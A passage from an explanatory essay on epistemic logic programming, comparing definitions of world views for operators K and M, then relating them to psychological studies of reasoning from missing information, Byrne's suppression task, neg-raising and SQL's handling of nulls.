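| {high, eligible}, {fair} | false | becomes a fact | {high, eligible, interview}, {fair, interview} | no |
| {high, eligible, interview}, {fair, interview} | false | becomes a fact | {high, eligible, interview}, {fair, interview} | yes |

*Revisiting Epistemic Specifications* (Truszczyński, 2011) shows that this is the only world view. No rule yields ~fair or ~high, so no answer set contains ~eligible, and K ~eligible is false. If K eligible were true, the interview rule would disappear and {fair} would be one of the answer sets. But {fair} doesn't contain eligible, so K eligible can't be true. Both conditions of the interview rule therefore hold in any world view, and the rule becomes a fact.

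The program now answers "yes" about the interview and still answers "unknown" about eligibility. Further rules, such as appointment ← K interview, can build on this. Fandinno and colleagues describe this as reasoning in layers, where each layer's rules depend on the finished world view of the layer below.

K and M are also useful for testing plans. Suppose an agent wants to shoot a turkey with a gun that may already be loaded, and loading a loaded gun is impossible. Each possible starting point has one answer set. One constraint requires K ~alive at the end, and another forbids M impossible. The plan "load, fire" kills the turkey from every starting point, but its first step is impossible if the gun is already loaded. The plan "fire, load, fire" satisfies both constraints.

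### Three negations of one claim

Programs can now negate a claim in three ways, and K and M also combine with these negations. In the table, e stands for "Mike is eligible", and the world view is the one above.

| Formula | Kind of negation | Condition | Mike's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ~e | strong | this answer set contains ~e | true in neither answer set |
| not e | default | this answer set doesn't contain e | true only where his grades are fair |
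| not K e | epistemic | at least one answer set doesn't contain e | true |
| not M e | default, applied to M | no answer set contains e | false |
| K ~e | strong, inside K | every answer set contains ~e | false |

Yi-Dong Shen and Thomas Eiter gave epistemic negation its own symbol in 2016. *About epistemic negation and world views in Epistemic Logic Programs* (2019) explains epistemic negation as "not provably true". This is the weakest of the three negations, since ~e implies "not e" in the same answer set, and "not e" in at least one answer set implies "not K e". If there is only one answer set, "not e" and "not K e" are equivalent, which is why the simpler interview rule worked for Brit and David. In the first section's terms, "not K e" corresponds to ¬Ke (not known) and K ~e to K¬e (known to be false).

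The operator M allows a more cautious closed-world assumption. In Gelfond's example, a suspect is extremely dangerous if he is both violent and a psychopath, and not dangerous if either is false. We assume a claim is false if the records give no reason to suspect it. Sam is recorded as violent or a psychopath. If we close the records with the rule ~p ← not p for each claim, each answer set contains one claim and the strong negation of the other. So the program concludes that Sam isn't dangerous, though the records don't rule out that he is both.

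Gelfond's alternative, ~p ← not Mp, makes p false only if no answer set contains it. With this rule, the program answers "unknown" about whether Sam is dangerous, but it has three world views. In one, both claims remain open. In each of the others, one claim is false only because the guess left it out. For example, if no answer set in the guess contains "psychopath", the rule yields ~psychopath, and the guess passes the check. Fandinno and colleagues consider it an open question whether the language can express every form of the closed-world assumption.

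### Beliefs that support themselves

Guesses can also justify positive beliefs in this way. Consider a program with the single rule

p ← Kp.

If W contains only the empty set, Kp is false, the rule disappears, and the only answer set is the empty one. If W contains only {p}, Kp is true, the rule becomes the fact p, and the only answer set is {p}. The original definition accepts both world views. But in the second, as with Moore's premise Bp → p, the agent believes p only because she believes it. This violates the principle that she should believe only what she is forced to believe.

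Fandinno and colleagues admit that nobody would write this rule on purpose, but reasonable rules can have the same effect. Suppose a town is reachable if a road leads to it from a town known to be reachable. Town a is reachable, one road leads from a to b, and roads lead from c to d and back. The original definition allows a world view in which c and d are reachable, each only because the other is known to be reachable.

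*Pearce's Characterisation in an Epistemic Domain* (Su, 2025) attributes this to the check, which replaces Kp with "true" whenever the guess makes it true, even if no rule has established p. The replacement is safe for conditions that begin with "not", because they require only a lack of evidence. It is also safe when other rules have already derived p.

Gelfond's 2011 revision keeps p as a condition when Kp is true in the guess, and drops only the K. For the guess {p}, the rule then becomes p ← p, which yields nothing, so the guess fails. But the revision still accepts some circular beliefs. Take the program

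- p or q
- p ← Kq
- q ← Kp

The first line supports only one of p and q, and the other two lines apply only if the agent already knows one of them. Under the guess {p, q}, those two lines become p ← q and q ← p. Together with "p or q", they yield both p and q, so the revision accepts a world view in which the agent believes both.

### What should "p if Mp" mean?

For the rule p ← Mp, the original definition again accepts two world views, one with no beliefs and one with p. Researchers disagree about which, if either, is wrong. Kahl and colleagues argued in 2015 that only the one with p should remain. They reasoned that Mp is easier to accept than p, because an agent can accept Mp if a single answer set contains p, so a ban on self-supporting claims needn't extend to Mp. Fandinno and colleagues reply that this argument doesn't show that the ban shouldn't extend to Mp.

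Shen and Eiter (2025), in *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle*, also want only p. They treat M as short for "not K not", so the rule means "accept p unless you can prove the contrary". Their example is a secretary who assumes that each member of a research group will attend the weekly meeting unless that member sends a notice of absence. If John has sent nothing, the secretary should conclude that he will attend.

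The conclusion about John is right, but the example doesn't decide what p ← Mp should mean. A programmer can treat a notice of absence as evidence for ~present and write

present ← member, not K ~present.

No rule yields ~present, so the original definition already gives this program exactly one world view, in which John is present.

Epistemic equilibrium logic, which Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig and Su introduced in 2015, gives a different answer. It builds on David Pearce's equilibrium logic, which defines answer sets without deleting any rules. Pearce compares what an agent assumes with what she has established. Her assumptions form an answer set if they satisfy the rules and establishing only some of the assumptions does not. Suppose she assumes p and has established nothing. In the extended logic Kp is then not established, so the rule p ← Kp is already satisfied and assuming p fails the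 test.

The same argument rejects p for the rule p ← Mp if M is an operator in its own right. If M is short for "not K not", the condition depends only on what she assumes, so assuming p triggers the rule and p is accepted. This explains why the survey by Fandinno and colleagues lists epistemic equilibrium logic as accepting no beliefs for this rule, while Shen and Eiter list it as accepting p.

### Requiring knowledge without giving evidence

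In 2019, Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro replaced case-by-case repairs with a general condition called *foundedness*. A world view is founded if its beliefs don't depend only on one another. Their definition accepts exactly the founded world views of the original definition.

The table compares the results of six definitions on four programs. Each world view shown has a single answer set, so the table lists what the agent believes. In the last two columns, the constraint ← not Kp requires the agent to know p. The "circle" is the program with p ← Kq and q ← Kp.

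| Definition | p ← Kp | p ← Mp | Circle, p required | "p or q", p required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1994) | nothing, or p | nothing, or p | p and q | no world view |
| Gelfond (2011) | nothing | nothing, or p | p and q | no world view |
| Kahl and colleagues (2015) | nothing | p | p and q | p |
| Epistemic equilibrium logic (2015) | nothing | nothing (p if M is short for "not K not") | p and q | p |
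| Shen and Eiter (2016) | nothing | p | p and q | p |
| Founded (2019) | nothing | nothing, or p | no world view | no world view |

Shen and Eiter's 2016 definition starts from the candidate world views of Kahl and colleagues and keeps those that make as many epistemic negations true as possible. Without the constraint, this removes the circular world view, because the alternative with the answer sets {p} and {q} makes both "not Kp" and "not Kq" true. The constraint rules out that alternative, so the definition keeps the circular world view.

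The last column matters for databases. Suppose a database records that Mike's grades are fair or high, and someone adds the requirement that the database establish that they are high. Under three of the definitions, it then follows that his grades are high, although the requirement contains no information about Mike. A definition avoids this if it satisfies *subjective constraint monotonicity*, the principle that adding a constraint on what is known may remove world views but never create new ones. The definitions with "no world view" in the last column satisfy it.

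Shen and Eiter reject this principle as a general requirement, and foundedness too. They consider this program:

- a or b
- b ← a
- c ← a
- ← not Kc

Without the constraint, the usual definition of answer sets gives only {b}, because {a, b, c} contains more than the rules require. Adding the constraint leaves no world view. Shen and Eiter argue that the first line offers a choice between a and b. Choosing b violates the constraint, while choosing a leads to b and c and satisfies it, so they expect the world view with the single answer set {a, b, c}.

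In place of the two conditions, they refine Gelfond's principle about forced beliefs into three principles:

- Assume that a basic claim is false in an answer set unless that leads to inconsistency.
- Assume that an epistemic negation in the program is true in a world view unless that leads to inconsistency.
- Accept an answer set only if its claims can be put in an order in which each one follows from rules and earlier claims, together with the assumptions about what is false.

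The second principle favours concluding p from the rule p ← Mp, because they read Mp as an epistemic negation. The third principle rules out concluding p from p ← Kp.

Their four-line program can represent two kinds of situation, and whether it is a counterexample depends on which one is meant. One of their applications is a holding company that wants to sell some subsidiaries while still making all its products, subject to strategic conditions. There, "a or b" is a choice between options, and a requirement is a good reason to choose the option that meets it. If "a or b" records what the college knows about Mike's grades, the requirement is no reason to believe one alternative over the other.

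### What the test programs can settle

Test programs can rule out a definition when nobody defends its result. For example, every later definition in the table rejects a self-supporting p for p ← Kp. Test programs can't settle a case like p ← Mp, where researchers disagree about the intended result. Shen and Eiter doubt that anyone could prove that a definition matches the intended solutions of every problem, and offer their principles as a way to compare definitions by intuition.

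Su does not choose a reading of M, since different readings may suit different problems, but looks for a structure that the definitions share. The proposed search for a world view first minimises what is true in each answer set, then minimises what the agent knows across all of them. For the first step, Su defines a simplified program that removes only "not", as in ordinary answer set programming. Conditions such as Kp therefore remain until rules establish them, so p ← Kp gives no support to p.

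Pearce showed that the answer sets of a program are exactly its models in equilibrium logic. Su extends this result to programs with K by translating between the models of several epistemic equilibrium logics and the models that pass the first step. Definitions that look unrelated can then be compared step by step, though the result doesn't show which of them to prefer.

Some of the disagreement is about whether K stands for knowledge or belief. The program rule p ← Kp expresses axiom T, "whatever is known is true". Under the 2011, 2015 and 2016 definitions, adding such a rule for every claim never changes the world views, as expected if K means knowledge. Under the original and founded definitions, these rules can change the world views, and K behaves more like Moore's belief operator.

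This difference leads to a program that defeats all six definitions. In terms of Mike's grades, a version of Fandinno and colleagues' example is:

- fair or high
- eligible ← K high
- ← not eligible
- high ← K high

The constraint in the third line requires Mike to be eligible. Without the last line, the program has no world view under the original and founded definitions, while under the other four it already follows that his grades are high. With the last line, this follows under all six. Foundedness doesn't prevent this conclusion, because "fair or high" counts as support for "high" in a world view that contains no answer set with "fair". Yet the program gives no more reason to think that Mike's grades are high than that they are fair.

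## Do these logics match how people reason with incomplete information?

Researchers judged the definitions of world views largely by what they themselves would conclude about Mike's grades. Psychologists have put similar questions to people who had no reason to favor a particular logic. The results give some support to rules for drawing conclusions from missing information, but people apply such rules selectively and are often not fully confident in the conclusions.

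### "I would remember it"

An interviewer asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was certain that he hadn't, because "It's not something that one would forget." Gentner and Collins (1981) tell this story in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* to introduce what they call the *lack-of-knowledge inference*, which Collins had already described in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*. The man's inference is Moore's argument about the elder brother, and we can write it with K for an agent with negative introspection. Let p be "I have shaken hands with Nixon".

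1. K(p → Kp) (he knows that he would know it)
2. ¬Kp (he finds no such memory)
3. K¬Kp (from 2, by axiom 5)
4. K¬p (from 1 and 3, by axiom K)

So the step from "not known" to "known to be false" is sound for this one claim, given line 1. Gentner and Collins predicted that people would trust the inference more when line 1 is more plausible, that is, when the event is memorable or the person is an expert.

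Fourteen undergraduates rated how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly yes). In one of the ten scenarios, they rated how likely someone who had seen an oriole and a starling was to have also seen a robin. In other questions, a niece remembered seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and participants rated how likely she was to have seen one and forgotten. The niece either knew a lot about birds or was five years old and knew very little. To make the sighting less memorable, the researchers replaced the robin with a wren.

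| Mean rating | Nothing said about memory | The person doesn't remember it |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 1.26 | −0.78 |
| Memorable events (robin) | 2.39 | −0.97 |
| Less memorable events (wren) | 0.12 | −0.59 |

Ratings fell by 3.36 points for the memorable events and by 0.71 for the others. The mean was −0.10, close to neutral, when the person who didn't remember was a novice, and −1.46 when that person was an expert.

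Part of the overall drop may come from the wording. "She has seen a robin and forgotten it" is a stronger claim than "she has seen a robin", so a student might rate it lower without reasoning about the niece's memory. The comparison between experts and novices avoids this problem because both versions used the same question.

Gentner and Collins also asked how people judge their own expertise. They suspected that we go by how many similar things we can recall. If I remember five birds but no robin, for example, I probably never saw a robin. In a second experiment, another 14 students read about people who remembered either two or five similar items. Missing memories lowered the ratings again, but by 1.32 points with two items and 0.63 with five, the reverse of what Gentner and Collins had predicted. They suggest that the longer lists drew attention to how likely the event was in the first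 place and away from what the person knew.

These results support the idea that people accept the premise p → Kp for particular claims, to different degrees. They are evidence against the idea that people make a blanket closed-world assumption, since a novice's lack of memory lowered the mean rating from 1.26 only to about neutral. They also concern other people's memories. For one's own, Gentner and Collins cite an experiment by Brewer and Treyens in which people had to say which objects they had seen in a room. Among the objects that hadn't been there, people rejected the most conspicuous ones with the most confidence.

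### When silence is evidence

Logic textbooks usually list the argument from ignorance, "nobody has shown that p, so p is false", as a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir find this surprising, because scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that such arguments are a legitimate form of inductive reasoning, and that the textbook cases are weak examples of it.

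Their approach uses probability. Suppose that p is "this drug has side effects", and that a test detects real side effects with probability s and raises a false alarm with probability f. After n independent tests that find nothing,

odds of p = earlier odds of p × ((1 − s) / (1 − f))ⁿ.

Start with p as likely as not, and let f be 5 per cent.

| Chance of detecting real side effects (s) | After one clean test | After fifty clean tests | After one positive test |
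|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 17 per cent | practically 0 | 94 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 49 per cent | 6 per cent | 67 per cent |

A clean result from a good test is strong evidence against side effects. One from a poor test is almost worthless by itself, though many of them together add up. The number s takes the place of p → Kp, since it measures how likely we would be to find out if p were true. The same reasoning shows why "Ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't" is a weak argument. Even if there were no ghosts, nobody would be likely to have proved that, so the lack of a proof barely changes the odds that they exist.

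In Oaksford and Hahn's experiment, people found arguments from negative results less convincing than arguments from positive ones, as in the table. They also found an argument more convincing when it had more evidence behind it and when the listener already leaned towards its conclusion. This is evidence against judging the step from ¬Kp to ¬p always valid or always a fallacy based on its form alone. The conclusion is also probabilistic, and none of the logics of knowledge in the earlier sections can express probabilities. For example, an answer set either contains ~p or doesn't, regardless of how many tests have been run.

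### A conclusion that people take back

Ruth Byrne (1989) gave people short arguments about a student. The simplest had two premises, "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write". Almost everyone concluded that she will study late. Byrne gave some participants an extra conditional, either "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library" or "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library". Only 38 per cent of those given the conditional about the library staying open still drew the conclusion, although in classical logic an extra premise never makes a valid argument invalid. Psychologists call this drop the *suppression effect*. Dietz and Hölldobler (2016), in *Byrne's Suppression Task*, list the possible answers as "she will", "she will not" and "I don't know whether she will", and most people given that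 conditional chose the last.

The task has four versions, each pairing the conditionals with a different fact. The first figure in each table cell is Byrne's percentage, as reprinted in Hölldobler's *Weak Completion Semantics and Abduction*. The second comes from a later, larger study by Dieussaert and colleagues, which Stenning and van Lambalgen use for their analysis in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008).

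| Fact given | Conclusion | Essay conditional only | With textbook | With library open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has an essay | She will study late | 96 / 90 | 96 / 94 | 38 / 60 |
| She has no essay | She won't study late | 46 / 49 | 4 / 22 | 63 / 49 |
| She will study late | She has an essay | 71 / 53 | 13 / 16 | 54 / 55 |
| She won't study late | She has no essay | 92 / 69 | 96 / 69 | 33 / 44 |

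In classical logic, the first and last rows are valid and the middle two are fallacies. The library premise suppresses the valid inferences, and the textbook premise suppresses the fallacies.

*Suppression and Belief Revision* (2005) calls the results of studies on this effect very consistent. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* (2015), pooled studies that asked people directly whether a conclusion follows, and found that only about half accept the first inference when the extra premise works like the one about the library. According to *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025), people endorse the four inferences in a stable order when the sentences are abstract, but with realistic content, how often they endorse each one depends on what they know about the subject.

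### Closing the world for exceptions

Byrne concluded that people reason with mental models of situations and not with formal rules. Stenning and van Lambalgen reply that her participants may be following rules perfectly well, but not the classical ones. On their account, people hear "if she has an essay, she will study late" as a rule that allows exceptions:

study ← essay, ~ab

Here ab means "something abnormal is the case", and ~ is Kleene's negation, so that ~ab is true only when ab is false. If nobody has mentioned an exception, people assume that there is none. They also take the rules they have heard to be the only ways in which she could come to study late. The three versions of the task then amount to different definitions:

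| Conditionals | What has been said about exceptions | "She will study late" amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | nothing | essay |
| Essay, textbook | nothing | essay or textbook |
| Essay, library | a closed library is an exception to the first rule, having no essay to the second | essay and library open |

If she has an essay to write, it follows in the first two rows that she will study late, but not in the third, because nobody has said whether the library is open. If she has no essay, it follows in the first and third rows that she won't study late, but not in the second, because she may still have a textbook to read.

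In this account, participants close the world for exceptions, assuming there are none unless they hear of one, but they don't treat every unstated claim as false. If they had also assumed that the library is closed because nobody had said it was open, they would have answered "she will not", but most answered "I don't know whether". This supports closing the world one claim at a time, as programmers do with rules like ~p ← not p. Stenning and van Lambalgen report further evidence that closing the world for exceptions is separate from closing it for other claims. In one group, the share who drew the first inference fell from 99 to 55 per cent when the library was mentioned, yet only 19 per cent concluded from her studying late that she had an essay.

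For the last two rows of the data, people have to reason from what she does back to an explanation. *A Computational Logic Approach to the Suppression Task* (Dietz, Hölldobler and Ragni, 2012) treats this as a search for the smallest sets of facts that would explain the observation. When an essay and a textbook would each explain why she studies late, a *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever follows from either explanation, and so concludes that she has an essay. A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what follows from both, and so concludes nothing about the essay. Between 13 and 16 per cent of participants drew the credulous conclusion. The sceptical policy resembles the operator K in a world view, under which a claim must hold in every answer set.

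Dietz and colleagues also corrected the logic. Stenning and van Lambalgen had used a version of Kleene's "if", which makes a rule unknown when both its sides are unknown, so the intended interpretation doesn't make all the rules true. Łukasiewicz's "if" makes such a rule true, which repairs the proofs. The usual completion of a program also makes a claim false if no rule has it as a conclusion, as with "she has a textbook to read". It then follows that a student with no essay to write won't study late, but only 4 per cent of Byrne's participants concluded this. Dietz and colleagues therefore leave such claims unknown.

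### What the percentages leave open

The model predicts one answer for each version, and the prediction counts as a success if that answer is the most popular. This is sometimes a weak test. For example, the model predicts that a student with no essay won't study late, but fewer than half of the participants agreed when they were given only the essay conditional. Group percentages also don't show whether any one person follows the same interpretation throughout.

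In *The Suppression Task Revisited*, a student paper for van Lambalgen's course, Trehan, Laloi and colleagues (2005) let ten people answer in their own words. Given the library conditional, six said that she will study late *if* the library is open. Four still said that she will study late, three of them because they assumed the library was open. Only one appeared to apply classical logic strictly. Given that she won't study late, seven answered that she has no essay *or* the library is closed. So "suppression" partly results from the choice of answers offered, since most people did draw a conclusion, one more careful than Byrne's design allowed. Ten participants are too few to settle how common each interpretation is.

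Conversations with participants show some of the reasoning directly. One participant was told that a woman was studying late and concluded that she had an essay. Asked about other reasons, the participant replied that she might be reading a very long book, but "as I understand it" only an essay keeps her there late. Stenning and van Lambalgen treat this as closed-world reasoning. The participant knows that other explanations exist but sets them aside because the speaker didn't mention them.

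Godden and Zenker (2015) reach a compatible conclusion in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*. They argue that on any prevailing reading of "if", the premises of the two fallacies don't support their conclusions without additional assumptions. One such assumption would be that the speaker has mentioned every relevant reason. A person who makes this assumption reasons correctly from it, though the assumption may be wrong.

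Cariani and Rips explain suppression without changing the definition of a valid argument. In their example, "If it was raining, Alicia got wet" is true when she got wet in all the rainy situations that people in the conversation are considering. Adding "If Alicia forgot her umbrella, she got wet" makes them also consider rainy situations where she remembered it and stayed dry, so the first sentence becomes false. People then withhold the conclusion because they no longer accept that premise. On this theory, the same happens if they are told only that she *might* have remembered her umbrella. Cariani and Rips tested their predictions on 47 students in three groups, who were told to consider whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They report that the results confirmed the predictions.

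Suppression is therefore evidence against the combined view that people read "if" as the classical →, hold on to every premise, and draw all the valid conclusions. It doesn't show which of these assumptions to give up. A system of rules with exceptions gives up the classical "if" and monotonic consequence, while Cariani and Rips give up the assumption that the premises stay fixed. Asking participants whether they still think the first conditional is true would help to tell the theories apart, since mentioning an exception doesn't make a rule that allows exceptions false.

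### "I don't think it will rain"

The evidence for the next case is not experimental but comes from judgements about ordinary sentences. "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't". The first section described this effect, neg-raising, and the hearer's assumption that the speaker has made up her mind. With that assumption, which the linguist Renate Bartsch used to explain the effect in 1973, the inference is a short one in ordinary logic:

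1. ¬Bp (what the sentence says)
2. Bp ∨ B¬p (the speaker has an opinion)
3. B¬p (from 1 and 2)

A speaker can withdraw line 2 without contradicting herself by adding "but I don't think it will stay dry either", and line 3 then no longer follows. Line 2 is also more plausible for "think" than for "be certain". If thinking that p requires only a little more than even odds, almost everyone who doesn't think it will rain thinks it won't. Certainty requires much more, so a person can easily be certain neither that it will rain nor that it won't, and "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't suggest "I'm certain it won't".

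The corresponding assumption for "know" leads to a contradiction. Someone who says "Mira doesn't know that the train is cancelled" takes for granted that the train *is* cancelled (c).

1. c (taken for granted)
2. ¬Kc (what the sentence says)
3. Kc ∨ K¬c (assuming that Mira has settled the matter)
4. K¬c (from 2 and 3)
5. ¬c (from 4, by axiom T)

Lines 1 and 5 conflict, so a hearer who accepts the sentence has to drop line 3. Axiom T thus helps explain why neg-raising occurs with "think" and not with "know". Neg-raising does not support ¬Bp → B¬p as a law of belief, because hearers supply the missing premise for one question at a time, much as they supply "there is no exception" in Byrne's task.

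### A query that returns nothing

SQL, the standard language for questioning databases, is a working system that uses three truth values. It marks a missing entry as *null*, treats any comparison with a null as unknown, and combines the results by Kleene's tables. Suppose that a station runs three trains, the 9.15, the 10.05 and the 11.20. A second table lists the cancelled ones. It contains the 9.15 and a null, because a clerk has recorded another cancellation without entering which train it was. Mira wants the trains that aren't cancelled:

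SELECT train FROM trains WHERE train NOT IN (SELECT train FROM cancelled)

| Train | Is it the 9.15? | Is it the null? | Is it in the list? | NOT IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.15 | true | unknown | true | false |
| 10.05 | false | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 11.20 | false | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The database returns only the rows for which the condition is true, and because of a single null there are none. The user sees the same empty result as if every train were cancelled.

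The same request is often written with NOT EXISTS, which asks for trains with no matching row in the list of cancellations:

SELECT train FROM trains WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM cancelled WHERE cancelled.train = trains.train)

This returns the 10.05 and the 11.20. For each of them, the inner query discards the null because its comparison is unknown, so it finds no matching row. The unknown has been treated as "false", which the outer NOT turns into "true".

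If the null stands for one of the two remaining trains, both queries give correct answers to different questions. NOT IN returns the trains *known not to be* cancelled, K¬p, and there are none. NOT EXISTS returns the trains *not known to be* cancelled, ¬Kp. Neither result shows that one of the two trains is certainly running. But SQL uses the same mark for a row created by mistake, and in that case the 10.05 and the 11.20 are both running and the empty answer from NOT IN is wrong.

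SQL also inherits Kleene's problem with excluded middle, and in this respect it falls short even as an account of what is known. A query for trains whose platform is 1 or is not 1 leaves out any train whose platform is null, although every train that has a platform meets the condition.

Toussaint, Guagliardo, Libkin and Sequeda (2022) surveyed 175 database practitioners online for *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, to document complaints about nulls that had long been anecdotal. Their survey is evidence about what users expect and where they have trouble with SQL. It helps in judging whether SQL is a good tool, but the logic of the example above would be the same even if every user found it natural.

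### Describing people or idealising a reasoner

A logic of knowledge can describe how people reason, or set a standard for a reasoner who never forgets or runs out of time. A case that refutes it as a description may not refute it as a standard.

| Case | The logic as a description | The logic as an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| A geometry student knows the rules but misses the answer | Refutes axiom K | Leaves it standing, since more thought would have supplied the answer |
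| Mira's app has failed, and she believes that she knows the train is running | Refutes axiom 5 | Refutes it too, for any agent who can be wrong about what she knows |
| People stop concluding that she will study late when the library comes up | Refutes the classical picture of how people use "if" | Leaves the inference standing, since they may have rejected a premise |
| A driver who hasn't looked gets the advice to cross | Refutes nothing, unless drivers would in fact wait | Refutes the rule cross ← not train |

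Data about drivers can't justify the rule in the last row. If most drivers crossed without looking, the rule would describe them accurately and still be dangerous. Likewise, if everyone in a survey accepted axiom 5, that wouldn't make it true of someone with a broken app.

Idealisation can be used to dismiss every awkward case, so it matters which limits it removes. Unlimited time and memory would let the geometry student find the answer, but they wouldn't give Mira any evidence that her app has failed. A defender of axiom 5 who also idealises away misleading evidence is changing Mira's situation rather than describing a better reasoner in it.

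Stenning and van Lambalgen complicate the ideal reading. Before a standard can apply, people have to decide what the sentences mean and whether unmentioned exceptions count, and they decide differently. Suppose they are told "if she has an essay, she will study late" and "she has no essay". Concluding "she won't study late" is a mistake for someone who reads the conditional as →, but correct for someone who takes it as the only rule about when she studies late. An intuition that the conclusion follows therefore can't refute classical logic until we know how the person interpreted the conditional.

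SQL and rule languages can be read in a third way, as designs. Their designers define what "not" does, so an intuition can't show that the definition is false. Mira's surprise at an empty list shows that the query didn't match the question she meant to ask.
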